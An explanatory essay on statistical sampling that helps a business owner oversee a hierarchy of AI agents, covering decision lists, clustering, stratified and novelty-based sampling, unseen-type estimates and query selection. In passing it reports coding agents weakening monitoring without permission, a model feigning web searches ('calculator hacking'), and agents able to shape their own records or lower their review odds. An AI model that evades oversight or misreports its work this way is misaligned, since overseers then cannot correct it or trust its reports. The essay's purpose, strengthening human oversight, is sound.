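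For questions of intent, a more serious limitation is that each answer in the model helps only one task. Suppose 40 agents are each holding a late return, and delay costs 1 per period for each return and 10 per period for a supplier decision. If only the owner can answer and every answer takes equally long, the owner should first answer the question whose delay costs most, so the supplier decision goes ahead of any single return. But if one answer would settle all 40 returns, delaying it costs 40 per period, so it should come before the supplier decision.

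## Listing the decisions and drawing a representative sample

If every customer-service agent is sure that the shop pays for boots returned three days late, none will escalate such a return or ask about it. A sampler can still show one to the owner if the decision is on the list it draws from, called the sampling frame. Compiling this list takes more judgment than drawing the sample.

### What goes on the list

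Agents' logs consist of steps, such as messages and tool calls, and one decision can take many steps. For example, one agent might read a customer's refund request, a second look up the delivery date, a third decide that the shop will pay, and a fourth send the money. A random sample of steps would over-represent long decisions like this one, and if the second step were drawn, the owner would have no decision to judge.

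It is simpler to list one decision for each thing the shop commits to or declines, such as a payment, an order or a refusal, and attach the earlier steps to it. It can be hard to tell which steps belong together. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, analysed a run in which a Claude agent wrote a machine-learning paper. The agent launched sub-agents 79 times, and 89% of the run's 13 million tokens came from delegated work. To trace how the agents built on each other's work, the researchers matched each file an agent opened with the agent that had last written to it. They found 922 such links but couldn't tell what 558 of them were for. Even a clear link shows only that an agent opened a file, not that it used the contents.

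The count also depends on the unit. Pilditch and colleagues merged the main agent's 580 outputs into 129 phases, each covering one kind of work. The retailer's count of 20 decisions per agent would be much larger if someone had counted steps instead.

Some choices are missing from the log because the agent never noticed making them. A delivery agent that always uses the same courier may never compare couriers, so its log lists shipments but no decision about which courier to use. A customer-service agent may answer the first question in an email and overlook the second, which asks for a refund, so the customer gets no refund even though the log shows no decision to refuse one.

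Auditors have the same problem with company accounts. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the US regulator of company audits, warns that auditors can't find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. To look for unrecorded sales, they can start from shipping documents instead. Similarly, the retailer could build its list from events that call for a decision, such as customers' emails, parcels arriving at the warehouse and contracts coming up for renewal. The list would then include an email asking for a refund even if no agent had acted on it.

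Other decisions are missing because nobody logs that part of the system. Pilditch and colleagues' file tracing left out some commands and direct messages between agents. In its sample of tool calls, Anthropic couldn't link calls from the same session or see whether a person reviewed an action afterwards. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that raw logs are flat text with no common format, though software makers are starting to adopt shared conventions called OpenTelemetry. Those would help the retailer merge its departments' records, but if its delivery agents negotiate with a courier's chatbot and the retailer never receives the chatbot's log, that log would still be missing. Agents may also influence the content of their own records, which no sampling method can correct.

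### Grouping records into decision types

With 11,100 entries a day, the owner also needs to know what kinds of decision the list contains. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built to do this for conversations with Claude:

- A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, for example of what the user asked for.
- A second model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
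- An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters by repeatedly assigning each one to the nearest cluster centre and moving the centres.
- A language model reads a sample from each cluster, gives it a title and arranges the clusters into broader categories.

Clio put 94% of 19,476 invented conversations under the right one of 20 known topics, compared with 5% for guessing. On harmful topics, it got 84% right. These tests were easier than discovering topics, because Clio was given the list. When people checked its results on real conversations, they judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster didn't clearly belong there. Clio cost $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. At that price, processing the retailer's records would cost about $5 a day if they were as short as those conversations.

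They probably wouldn't be. Clio's summaries failed mainly on long conversations about several topics, where they left some requests out, and agents' records are often long and varied. The retailer should also ask for a summary of what the agent chose, what else it could have done and which circumstances mattered. If the summary reads "refunded a pair of boots", late and on-time returns will end up in the same cluster, and no single ruling could cover both.

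Newer tools offer more ways to form the groups. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains how Docent, a program for studying agents' records, can have one model summarise each transcript and another sort the summaries into categories, then split the largest categories again. Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, groups individual steps and compares four methods:

| Method | Cost per step | What puts a step in a group |
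|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Low | Similarity to other steps |
| Text patterns | None | Particular words or numbers |
| Decision model | Medium | A written definition |
| Full language model | High | A written definition |

A decision model picks from a fixed set of answers without writing any text. Dar's version can also answer "none of these", though this part of Taxi is still experimental. Taxi also currently needs modification to handle multi-agent systems.

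Written definitions work better than embeddings for standing decisions. Embeddings would probably put a return on day 29 next to one on day 31 because the records are nearly identical, even though the shop's policy treats them differently. If the log has a field for days since delivery, a simple filter can separate them. However, a fixed set of definitions goes out of date, and Dar warns that it can force new behaviour into old categories.

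*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) groups actions first by agent and then by meaning, which suits its aim of finding the agent that caused a failure. The retailer should ignore which agent acted when the aim is to learn intent, because ten agents handling late returns all need the same ruling.

Grouping the same records twice can give different results. Pilditch and colleagues had Claude label each of the 580 outputs five times, and all five labels agreed for 82% of them. They note that agreement doesn't show that a label is right. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises comparing labels with human judgments on records from every category, including records in which the software found nothing.

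Badly drawn groups don't bias an estimate of how often agents go wrong, provided each decision belongs to exactly one group and has a known chance of selection. But a standing decision applied to such a group will settle some cases the owner never meant it to cover.

### What a random sample supports

In a simple random sample, every decision on the list has the same chance of selection. The share of sampled decisions that the owner rejects is an unbiased estimate of the share they would reject if they saw every decision. Suppose the owner judges 30 decisions a day for 10 days and rejects 6 of the 300, or 2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 4.3%, so the agents probably make between 100 and 480 decisions a day that the owner would reject. Halving that interval would take about four times as many sampled decisions.

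The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the hierarchy. According to the PCAOB's standard, the number of items in a population has virtually no effect on the sample size an auditor needs, unless the population is very small. So 300 cases would give about the same interval if the retailer had ten times as many agents.

The sample has to be random. An example in Docent's documentation takes the first 100 transcripts in order of their ID, and *A framework for verifiable analysis of AI behavior* (2026) takes the first 200 runs the same way. This works if the IDs are random. If the retailer numbers its decisions as they happen, taking the first ones would show the owner only what the agents did just after midnight.

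If the owner rejects none of n sampled decisions, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad decisions is below roughly 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − r)ⁿ, the chance of finding no bad decisions in n cases when the true rate is r, to 5% and solving for r. After 30 cases, the limit is about 10%, or 1,110 decisions a day. After 300, it is 1%. PCAOB gives a matching example, in which an auditor who finds no failures in 60 items may accept that the rate is probably below 5%.

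The rule also works for checking whether the list is complete. If somebody picks 60 returned parcels at random in the warehouse and finds a decision on the list for each, the list is probably missing fewer than 5% of returns.

These figures assume that the owner recognises every bad decision they see. If the owner catches only a share c of them, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (c × n). A careful owner who catches 80% and finds no bad decisions in 300 cases gets a limit of 1.25%. An owner who rushes through the 300 cases in half an hour, catches only 7% of bad decisions and also finds none gets a limit of 14%, which is higher than the 12.5% the careful owner would get from 30 cases.

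Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives rates of this kind from real use. Its automated judges found that coding agents had seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of 4,990 public transcripts and 0.0% of 3,671 transcripts from Transluce's own staff. If 0.0% means no cases at all, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.08% for the staff rate. The two groups evidently differ by far more than chance would explain, so the retailer could not learn much about its own agents from either rate.

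### Making sure that important decisions appear

Suppose the day's 11,100 decisions consist of 10,000 refunds, 1,000 purchases and 100 contract changes. A proportional sample of 30 contains about 27 refunds, 3 purchases and no contract changes. A simple random sample of 30 each day would include a contract change about once every four days. If the retailer instead fixed the numbers at 27, 3 and 0, contract changes could never be selected, and the sample would not represent the whole list.

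Stratified sampling means drawing a set number at random from each type. The retailer could require at least five of each, which gives 20 refunds, 5 purchases and 5 contract changes. Dubois and colleagues recommend such oversampling for small categories that matter a great deal, such as mental-health crises among a chatbot's conversations.

Oversampling distorts the overall rate unless somebody corrects for it. Suppose that over 20 days the owner rejects 8 of 400 refunds, 5 of 100 purchases and 20 of 100 contract changes. That is 33 of 600, or 5.5%, but contract changes make up a sixth of the sample and less than 1% of the list. The correction counts each rejected case as many times as the number of decisions it stands for:

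- estimated bad decisions = sum over all types of (rejected cases × decisions of that type ÷ cases drawn from that type)

Each sampled refund stands for 500 refunds, each purchase for 200 and each contract change for 20. The 33 rejections therefore stand for 5,400 bad decisions over the 20 days, or 270 a day. The corrected rate is 2.4%, less than half the uncorrected one.

The retailer could also weight decisions by the money at risk. Suppose an average refund is worth $50, a purchase $1,000 and a contract change $10,000, for a total of $2.5 million a day. The sampler lists the decisions, counts through their dollars from a random starting point and takes the decision containing every 83,333rd dollar, which gives 30 selections. On average, these are 6 refunds, 12 purchases and 12 contract changes. A $50 refund has a 1 in 1,667 chance of selection, so each one selected counts 1,667 times in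 the estimate. A contract change worth $100,000 is certain to be selected.

The table compares the three designs after 20 days, assuming that the owner would reject 2% of refunds, 5% of purchases and 20% of contract changes. At those rates, bad decisions would involve $260,000 a day.

| | Simple random | At least five of each | By money at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds, purchases and contract changes a day | 27, 2.7, 0.3 | 20, 5, 5 | 6, 12, 12 |
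| Margin of error for the overall rate | ±1.2 points | ±1.3 points | ±2.3 points |
| 95% interval for contract changes | 4% to 62% | 13% to 29% | 15% to 26% |
| Margin of error for the $260,000 | ±$380,000 | ±$90,000 | ±$60,000 |
| Days between slightly late returns | 9 | 13 | 42 |

Requiring five decisions of each type looks like the best default. It barely affects the overall rate and makes the estimate for contract changes far more useful. Weighting by money gives the best estimate of losses but, like an escalation rule based on stakes, it rarely shows small decisions that come up often, so the owner would see a slightly late return only about every six weeks. None of the designs guarantees that a type too rare to have its own group will appear.

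Money is also an incomplete measure of stakes, since a rude email costs nothing to send. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of each tool call from 1 to 10, and the retailer could use similar ratings as weights. Anthropic treats its ratings as good for comparing actions but not as precise measurements. That is enough here, because a wrong rating makes the estimate less precise without biasing it, as long as every decision keeps some chance of selection and the sampler records that chance. An agent shouldn't rate its own decisions, because it could then lower their chance of review.

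### Keeping the sample apart from hand-picked cases

Financial auditors also examine large items, but they keep them separate from the sample. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor individually examines any item too important to leave to chance, such as one where a single error could exceed the amount the auditor can tolerate, and samples only from the rest. The auditor then projects the errors in the sample onto the items it was drawn from. For example, if a sample of 50 items out of 1,000 contains $3,000 of overstatements, the projection is $60,000. The auditor adds the errors found in the large items without projecting them. In Britain, the FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* also has a separate section on selecting key items.

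The retailer should label each case the same way. If escalations take 15 of the owner's 30 daily places and the day's largest decisions take 5, 10 remain for the random sample, so collecting 300 random cases takes a month. Counting escalations toward the 300 would make the agents seem worse than they are.

Two other auditing practices are useful here. When auditors testing a company's controls can't check a selected item because its paperwork is missing, they ordinarily count it as a failure. The same rule would help the retailer, because replacing unclear records with clearer ones would remove the worst-documented decisions from the estimate. Auditors also ask whether an error came from misunderstood instructions or from carelessness. For the retailer, misunderstood instructions suggest that the agents have the owner's intent wrong, while carelessness suggests that an agent needs fixing.

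Unlike an auditor, who samples a year that is already over, the owner makes rulings that change how the agents behave while sampling continues. If the owner stops refunds for late returns on day 10, a 20-day average mixes the old behaviour with the new. Comparing the days before the ruling with the days after avoids this, but it takes many cases. The owner would need about 1,900 random cases from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the overall rate from 2.4% to 1.2%. At 30 cases a day, that means sampling for two months before the ruling and two months after. A sample drawn only from late returns would show the ruling's effect within days.

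## Finding rare and new kinds of decision

Suppose 11 customers a day ask the retailer to deliver to a hospital ward, and the delivery agents cancel all 11 orders because they can't verify the address. The owner might well want those parcels sent. But the agents are too confident in the cancellations to escalate them, and the cancellations are unlikely to have their own group in the sample because they make up only 0.1% of the day's 11,100 decisions.

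### How long a random sample takes

The reasoning behind the rule of three also shows how long a rare type takes to appear. If the type makes up a share p of all decisions and the owner sees n random ones, then

- chance of seeing the type at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
- draws needed for a 95% chance = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 ÷ p

For the hospital orders, the second formula gives 2,995 draws, which is 100 days at 30 a day. By then the agents will have cancelled about 1,100 orders. The average wait for the first cancelled order to appear among the draws is 33 days, and it triples if only 10 of the owner's 30 daily cases are random.

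Software can read much more than the owner can. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, calculated how rare a new kind of misbehaviour could be before OpenAI's automated audit might miss it. They assumed the audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 ChatGPT replies, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. The limit was 0.00286% of replies, or 20 appearances on average. By the same standard, a program that read every decision at the retailer could detect the hospital orders within two days. So it makes sense to search the whole record by machine and show the owner only what the search finds.

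The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's traffic. Williams and colleagues also report that auditing simulated conversations would have revealed "calculator hacking" before OpenAI released GPT-5.1. The model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They consider this limited evidence, because the behaviour was fairly common. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, audited eight test suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The shop's owner therefore can't rely on sampling to catch a single decision that could ruin the business.

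### Estimating what the owner has not seen

Even a small sample contains evidence about what it missed. The Good–Turing estimate uses the types that appeared exactly once:

- share of coming decisions whose type is unseen ≈ types that appeared exactly once ÷ decisions sampled

If 24 types appeared once each in 300 random decisions, about 8% of coming decisions, or 888 a day, will be of types not in the sample. This is because 24 of the 300 sampled decisions have a type that doesn't appear among the other 299, so a decision drawn after 299 others has about an 8% chance of being a new type.

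Alan Turing developed the method while breaking the Enigma code during the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. McAllester and Schapire prove in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that, for a sample of n decisions, the estimate is at most 1/n too high on average, or a third of a percentage point for 300 decisions. The estimate from a single sample can be much further off. Their 95% upper limit adds 4.56 × √(ln 60 ÷ n) to the estimate, which is 53 points for 300 decisions. With 24 one-off types, the estimated unseen share is therefore 8%, but the upper limit is 61%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 34,000 decisions, which is three years of the owner's cases but about three days of the hierarchy's record.

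A later result, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates, gives a margin of about 30 points either way. Both limits are loose because they hold for every possible mix of types. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the typical error is much smaller, about 4.5 points for 300 draws even with the worst mix. The true share is therefore probably below 17%. When the true share is tiny, the estimate can be wrong by a large factor, and no method avoids this for every mix (*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, 2014).

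A limit calculated for a fixed sample can fail if the owner checks the estimate every evening and stops once it looks low enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs a limit that holds at every check. It imagines a gambler who bets that the chance of meeting a new kind of failure is below, say, 10%. The gambler loses money when a new kind appears and gains a little when none does, and the odds are fair if the chance is exactly 10%. If the gambler's money grows twentyfold, the chance has very probably fallen below 10%.

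Li and colleagues tested this on real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, which would be more than three months of the owner's cases. They could also have a cheaper model label most of the sessions. That model was right only 82% of the time, so the method checked a random tenth of its labels and corrected for its errors. This took 8,943 sessions, but only 896 needed careful labels, which would be about a month of the owner's cases. Their limit on the chance of a new kind of failure doesn't measure how much harm an unseen failure would do, and they leave groups of interacting agents to future work.

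Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. *STADS* (2018) applies their methods to software testing. Anne Chao's lower bound on the number of unseen species is the square of the number of species seen exactly once, divided by twice the number seen exactly twice. If 24 types of decision appeared once and 12 appeared twice, at least 24 more types probably exist. If exactly 24 more exist, each averages 37 decisions a day, nearly as many as the slightly late returns.

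Another formula, which *UCS* (2026) uses to choose examples for language models, predicts how many new types further draws will bring. If f₁ types appeared once, f₂ twice and f₃ three times, and the new sample is t times as large as the old one, then

- expected new types = t × f₁ − t² × f₂ + t³ × f₃ − …

With f₃ = 7, the next 30 cases should contain about 2.3 new types. For the next 3,000 cases, t is 10 and the terms are 240, −1,200 and 7,000, so the estimate is useless. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) therefore uses a smoothed version to predict further ahead.

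All these figures depend on how finely the decisions are divided into types. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, divided the same 1,533 snippets of movement data into 14 types, then 44, then 78, and the share of the data in types with too few examples rose each time. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that treating paraphrases as separate types also inflates the estimate. If all refunds count as one type, the owner will have seen that type on the first day, but if returning boots and returning a coat count as different types, new types will seem to keep appearing.

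For the retailer, a decision should count as new if no standing decision settles it. Li and colleagues' method has a similar option, which counts a failure as new if existing fixes wouldn't prevent it. Their guarantee requires that a kind never becomes new again once it is covered, so the count should restart whenever the owner narrows a standing decision. The estimates also assume that future decisions will resemble past ones, so they can show that the sample missed something like the hospital orders but can't predict a change such as a courier strike.

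### Scoring decisions for novelty

A novelty score measures how much a decision differs from earlier ones, often as the distance from its embedding to the nearest cluster of past decisions. For example, it should pick out the first request to deliver to a ship. The score needs a cut-off because clustering alone can hide new types of decision. In the simplest version of Dar's system, every new step joins the nearest existing cluster, however far away it is.

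A cut-off can make far too many decisions look new. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) clustered 250,706 mismatches found in agent skills (add-on packages for agents), and 35% fitted no cluster. At that rate, the retailer would have over 3,800 unclassified decisions a day. Many would probably be ordinary decisions with odd wording or a garbled record.

Results on language-model agents look better than this, but the tests use unrealistic mixtures of normal and anomalous runs. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) trained a detector on agents' runs, and it caught 86% and 92% of the anomalies in two outside collections. Standard novelty methods did badly on the paper's main tests. The two collections consisted mostly of anomalies, so they are a weak test for false alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) finds a similar problem in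 tests of security detectors. In one test set, 38.7% of runs contained attacks.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of unusual decisions and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. If half the decisions are unusual, 95% of its alarms are correct. If only the 11 hospital orders are unusual, the detector flags 10 of them and about 554 other decisions, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. The owner could look only at the decisions with the highest scores, but would still need to know what was unusual about each one. *TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose models often failed to identify where in an agent's run the anomaly occurred.

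A detector might not flag the hospital orders, because their records look just like those of orders to fake addresses, which the agents are right to cancel. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that some behaviour is anomalous only relative to the task's purpose. A model that reads each decision alongside the owner's instructions is more likely to flag such behaviour than a score based on distance, though it may misunderstand the owner in the same way the agents do.

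Agents sometimes reveal a new type of decision by attempting an action that nobody has defined, such as issuing store credit in a shop that doesn't offer it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) treats the refusal of such an action as a discovery. It also warns that an agent may fill the record by retrying the same action, so the retailer should count each kind of attempt once.

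### Choosing a sample for its spread

A novelty score can fill the top 30 places with copies of the same strange request. Methods that select for variety avoid this by comparing the selected decisions with each other. Core-set selection starts with one decision and repeatedly adds the one farthest from all those already picked. Its 30 picks could easily cover 30 types, whereas a random 30 would be mostly refunds.

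A determinantal point process draws a set at random but favours sets whose members differ. The probability of drawing a set is proportional to the determinant of a table of similarities between its members. For two decisions with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². This is about 0.10 for two late returns with a similarity of 0.95, and 0.96 for a late return and a supplier contract with a similarity of 0.2, so the process is about ten times as likely to draw the second pair.

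Both methods work well for a first survey of a large record. Core-set selection is especially prone to false alarms, because a corrupted entry is far from everything else and so is among the first picked. A determinantal process can skip it on some days. Neither method is likely to find the hospital orders if their embeddings lie in the middle of the other cancellations. The orders are more likely to stand apart if the summaries include the agent's reason and the kind of address.

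The evidence comes from research on systems other than language-model agents. *An End-to-End Framework for Functionality-Embedded Provenance Graph Construction and Threat Interpretation* (2026) picks dissimilar entries from each hour or so of a computer's system logs, then starts a new cluster for any entry that falls outside the existing ones. *SIMILAR* (2021), on training classifiers, recommends selecting with a determinant until rare classes turn up. The same order would suit the retailer, which could first select varied decisions from the record, then search for particular types once it knows what they are.

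### Quotas for new types and pooling across branches

If software sorts every decision into types and records when each type first appeared, the retailer can reserve places for types first seen this week. If the hospital orders had been their own type, the owner would have seen one within days of the first cancellation. This quota applies to a type as soon as it appears, whereas stratified sampling requires somebody to have listed the type already.

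The main false alarms come from how decisions are sorted into types. If someone redraws the clusters, dozens of old types will look new the next day. The retailer can avoid this by also sorting last month's decisions into the new clusters and excluding any type that appears among them. Seasonal decisions are harder to classify, because a question about Christmas delivery is new this week but the owner may have settled it last year. It should count as new only if no standing decision covers it.

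The calculator-hacking result is modest evidence for this approach, since Williams and colleagues' audit also compares behaviour with a list of known types and adds whatever doesn't fit. The approach depends on the audit recognising that something is new, so the quota would fail if an agent filed hospital orders under "invalid address".

As with escalated questions, the retailer should pool decision types across the hierarchy before deciding which are rare, because 50 requests a week to pay in instalments look like one-offs if each middle-layer agent sees only one. But pooling produces false matches when departments use the same word for different things. In customer service, a "return" is a parcel from a customer, while in purchasing it may be stock going back to a supplier.

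Pooling can also make a type of decision look more common than it is. If a managing agent tells its ten agents to offer free delivery, their first ten offers all result from the manager's one decision. The owner should see the manager's instruction, with the ten offers attached. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* describes methods that judge each agent's part of a run separately and then combine the judgments with the context of the whole run. These methods could help trace such copies to their source.

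The branches can still have different quotas. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) divides requests among several sources according to each one's estimated share of unseen items. Suppose the random sample contains 60 decisions from customer service and 60 from purchasing, and that one customer service decision and 12 purchasing decisions are each the only one of their type. The next decision from purchasing is then roughly 12 times as likely to be of a new type as the next one from customer service. Purchasing should get most of the exploratory places until its estimated share of unseen types falls.

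### Inventing situations that have not occurred

If the retailer has never had a product recall, searching its records won't find a decision about one, so someone has to invent the case. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) does this systematically for agents that use tools. It classifies each test case by what goes wrong, where in the agent's work it happens and the scenario. A case counts as new if no existing case has the same fault in the same place, or if some do but a language model judges that their scenarios are different. The retailer could make a similar grid, with events such as recalls, strikes and data leaks on one side and the departments they would affect on the other, and invent a case for each empty cell that seems plausible.

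A false alarm here is an implausible case. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) warns that searching for a bad behaviour can turn up examples too rare to matter in practice, and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. For example, a model asked for unusual shop decisions will readily produce a case where a customer wants to pay in gold. The owner can reject it in seconds, but it still takes up one of the 30 places.

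An invented case can also help to find real ones. For example, someone could imagine an order for a hospital ward before seeing a real one, then search the record for similar decisions. *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (2020) found that one example of a rare class could greatly speed up its discovery, though some examples worked better than others. Once the search finds a few real examples, it can use them to find more. In *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020), directed search with 2,000 labels found about 40% of the pictures of goats and of electric pianos in a large collection, while random draws found about 1%. Decisions are harder to match than pictures. If the search finds a real hospital order, the owner should see it instead of the invented one.

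### Ordinary decisions in a new combination

Suppose the pricing agent takes 30% off a pair of $64 boots, the marketing agent sends out a 20% coupon, and a customer-service agent gives $10 off for a late parcel. The owner has approved decisions like all three before. But together they bring the price down to $25.84 for boots that cost the shop $35. Scoring the novelty of each decision separately would miss this, because all three are routine.

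The retailer can find such combinations by linking decisions that affect the same order, customer or product, whichever agents made them. It can then check the combined result against a simple limit, such as the cost of the boots. The owner should see the whole chain as one case, since a ruling on any one discount would not address their combined effect.

The circumstances of a single decision can also combine in new ways. Pal and colleagues point out that the number of possible combinations is the product of the numbers of values each circumstance can take. Six circumstances with five possible values each give 15,625 combinations, more than the retailer's decisions in a day. New combinations will therefore turn up constantly, and most will be of no interest. Pairs of values are more manageable, since the same six circumstances give only 375.

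Comparing a new pair with how often it would have appeared by chance helps to show whether it matters. Suppose that 10% of refunds go to new customers and 2% go to a different card from the one that paid. If the two were unrelated, about 200 of every 100,000 refunds would combine them. If none has done so in 100,000 refunds and one appears today, something was probably preventing the combination, perhaps a fraud check that has stopped working. That refund is worth one of the owner's places. A pair that chance alone would produce only every few years isn't worth a place just because it has appeared for the first time.

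*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* uses fixed rules to assign mismatches to known categories and a language model to discover compound ones. A model could similarly help the retailer by proposing pairs that seem to raise a new question. It would probably propose too many, so someone would have to check a sample before giving the proposals regular places.

### Dividing the owner's 30 cases

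A reasonable starting point is to give half the cases to known types and half to types the owner has never ruled on. In this table, a type is known if the owner has ruled on it, rare if it has been in the record for more than a week without a ruling, and new if it first appeared this week or hasn't occurred yet.

| Types | Cases a day | How to choose them |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 15 | 10 drawn at random from the whole list, 5 from escalations and other checks |
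| Rare | 9 | One decision from each type, starting with those that come up most often or cost most |
| New | 6 | 3 from types first seen this week, 1 with a high novelty score, 1 new combination, 1 invented |

Nearly all of the ten random cases will be of known types, but a few will be of types not seen before. The random cases show how often the agents go wrong and keep the Good–Turing count up to date. Escalations of rare or new types can take places in those groups, but they should never replace the random cases.

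Rare types get nine places because rulings on them can be worth a lot. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the owner would overrule the agents on the hospital orders, and each wrong cancellation costs $10. A ruling is then worth $55 a day, so waiting 33 days for a random sample to include one of these orders would cost about $1,800. At nine a day, the owner could also work through a backlog of 100 rare types in 12 days, after which some of these places could go to other cases.

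New types get only six places because the methods for finding them raise many false alarms. Dividing the six among four methods makes sense because each method misses different things. The quota depends on the types, while the novelty score depends on the wording. Neither can find a situation that hasn't happened.

The retailer should record which of these cases lead to a ruling that changes what the agents do. If none of the 30 cases with high novelty scores leads to such a ruling in a month, then by the rule of three probably fewer than 10% of such cases are useful, and their place should go to another method. If the share of one-off types in the random sample stays well below 8% for several months, some of the 15 places for rare and new kinds of decision can go back to escalations.

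## Choosing the cases that tell most about intent

Once a type of decision has one of the owner's 30 daily places, query selection calculates which decision of that type to show.

### How a selector picks a case

The selector starts with several candidate versions of the owner's intent, each definite enough to predict a ruling. A language model can write them from the owner's instructions and past rulings. The selector then works in rounds:

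- For every available case, it predicts the ruling that each candidate implies.
- It scores each case by how much the ruling would help to decide between the candidates, and shows the owner the case with the highest score.
- It multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability that the candidate gave to the owner's actual ruling, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
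- It recalculates the scores and starts again.

With 20 candidates and 11,100 decisions, the selector has to make 222,000 predictions. It has to make them only once a day, because a ruling changes how probable each candidate is but does not change these predictions.

The selector needs to recalculate the scores after each ruling. If it filled all its places from the first set of scores, it might show the owner a dozen slightly late returns. But choosing one case at a time can miss a case that is useful mainly because of the question it makes possible next. Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, prove that choosing one at a time loses at most 1/e, or about 37%, of the information that the best set of questions would bring. They assume that a question adds less information the more answers the selector already has.

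### Three ways to score a case

The simplest rule picks the case whose ruling would remove the most candidates. If candidates with a combined probability of a predict payment and the rest predict refusal, a payment removes 1 − a and a refusal removes a. On average, then,

- expected share of candidates removed = a × (1 − a) + (1 − a) × a = 2a(1 − a)

This is highest when the candidates split evenly.

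Expected information gain uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Entropy is the negative of the sum, over all candidates, of each candidate's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability. Four equally likely candidates have an entropy of 2 bits, and a single certain candidate has an entropy of zero.

- expected information gain = entropy of the candidates now − average entropy of the candidates after the ruling

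The total uncertainty about the candidate and the ruling together is the same whichever of them the selector learns first, so there is another way to write the gain:

- expected information gain = entropy of the ruling − average entropy of the ruling if the selector knew the right candidate

In this form, a case scores well if the selector can't predict the ruling but the owner would have no trouble making it.

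The third rule is about regret, which is how much worse the agents do than they would if they knew the owner's policy.

- expected reduction in regret = expected regret now − average expected regret after the ruling

This is the value of information, summed over all the later decisions the ruling would affect. A disagreement between candidates adds to this value only if settling it would change what the agents do.

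### One round with four refund policies

The agents once thought it an even chance that the owner would refuse a slightly late return. Suppose other rulings have since lowered that chance to 25%, and four policies remain, all equally likely:

- Strict: refuse after day 30.
- Grace week: pay until day 37.
- Two months: pay until day 60.
- Generous: pay until day 80.

Three cases are available. The first is a return on day 33, and the hierarchy handles 40 of these a day. The second is a return on day 45, and two of these arrive a day. The third is a pair of boots returned on day 20 with scuffs that the customer or the courier could have caused. All four candidate policies allow refunds on day 20, so the owner's ruling depends on who they think caused the scuffs, and the chance of payment is 50% under each policy. A wrong decision costs $10, as before.

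| Case | Candidates removed (score) | Information gain | Regret removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 33 | 1.5 | 0.81 bits | $105 a day |
| Day 45 | 2 | 1 bit | $10 a day |
| Scuffed boots, day 20 | 2 | 0 bits | $0 |

On day 33, a refusal would leave only the strict policy, and a payment would leave three policies with an entropy of 1.58 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.58, or 1.19 bits, down from 2 bits, so the gain is 0.81 bits. A ruling on day 45 would leave two policies either way, so the gain is 1 bit.

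Without a ruling, the agents' best guess is to pay for day-33 returns, which has a 25% chance of being wrong and costs $100 a day over 40 returns. For day-45 returns, they have a 50% chance of being wrong whether they pay or refuse, which costs $10 a day. A ruling on day 33 saves the whole $100 and, on average, half of the $10. A ruling on day 45 saves the $10 but none of the $100. If the owner refused to pay on day 45, the strict and grace-week policies would still be equally likely, so the agents would be no better at handling day 33 than before.

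Information gain therefore picks day 45, while the regret rule picks day 33. The removal rule gives day 45 and the scuffed boots the same score. When predictions are uncertain, its score is 1 minus the sum of the squared chances of each ruling, which is one half for both cases. Multiplying that by the four candidates gives 2, although a ruling on the scuffs would remove none of them.

Suppose the owner sees the day-33 return and pays the refund. If that ruling is reliable, it rules out the strict policy, and showing the owner a day-45 return would now save about $7 a day. If the owner pays there too, only the two-month and generous policies remain. They lead to different decisions on a day-70 return, so that case has an information gain of one full bit. But if the shop's return labels expire after 60 days, no such parcel can arrive, and the case scores zero under the regret rule.

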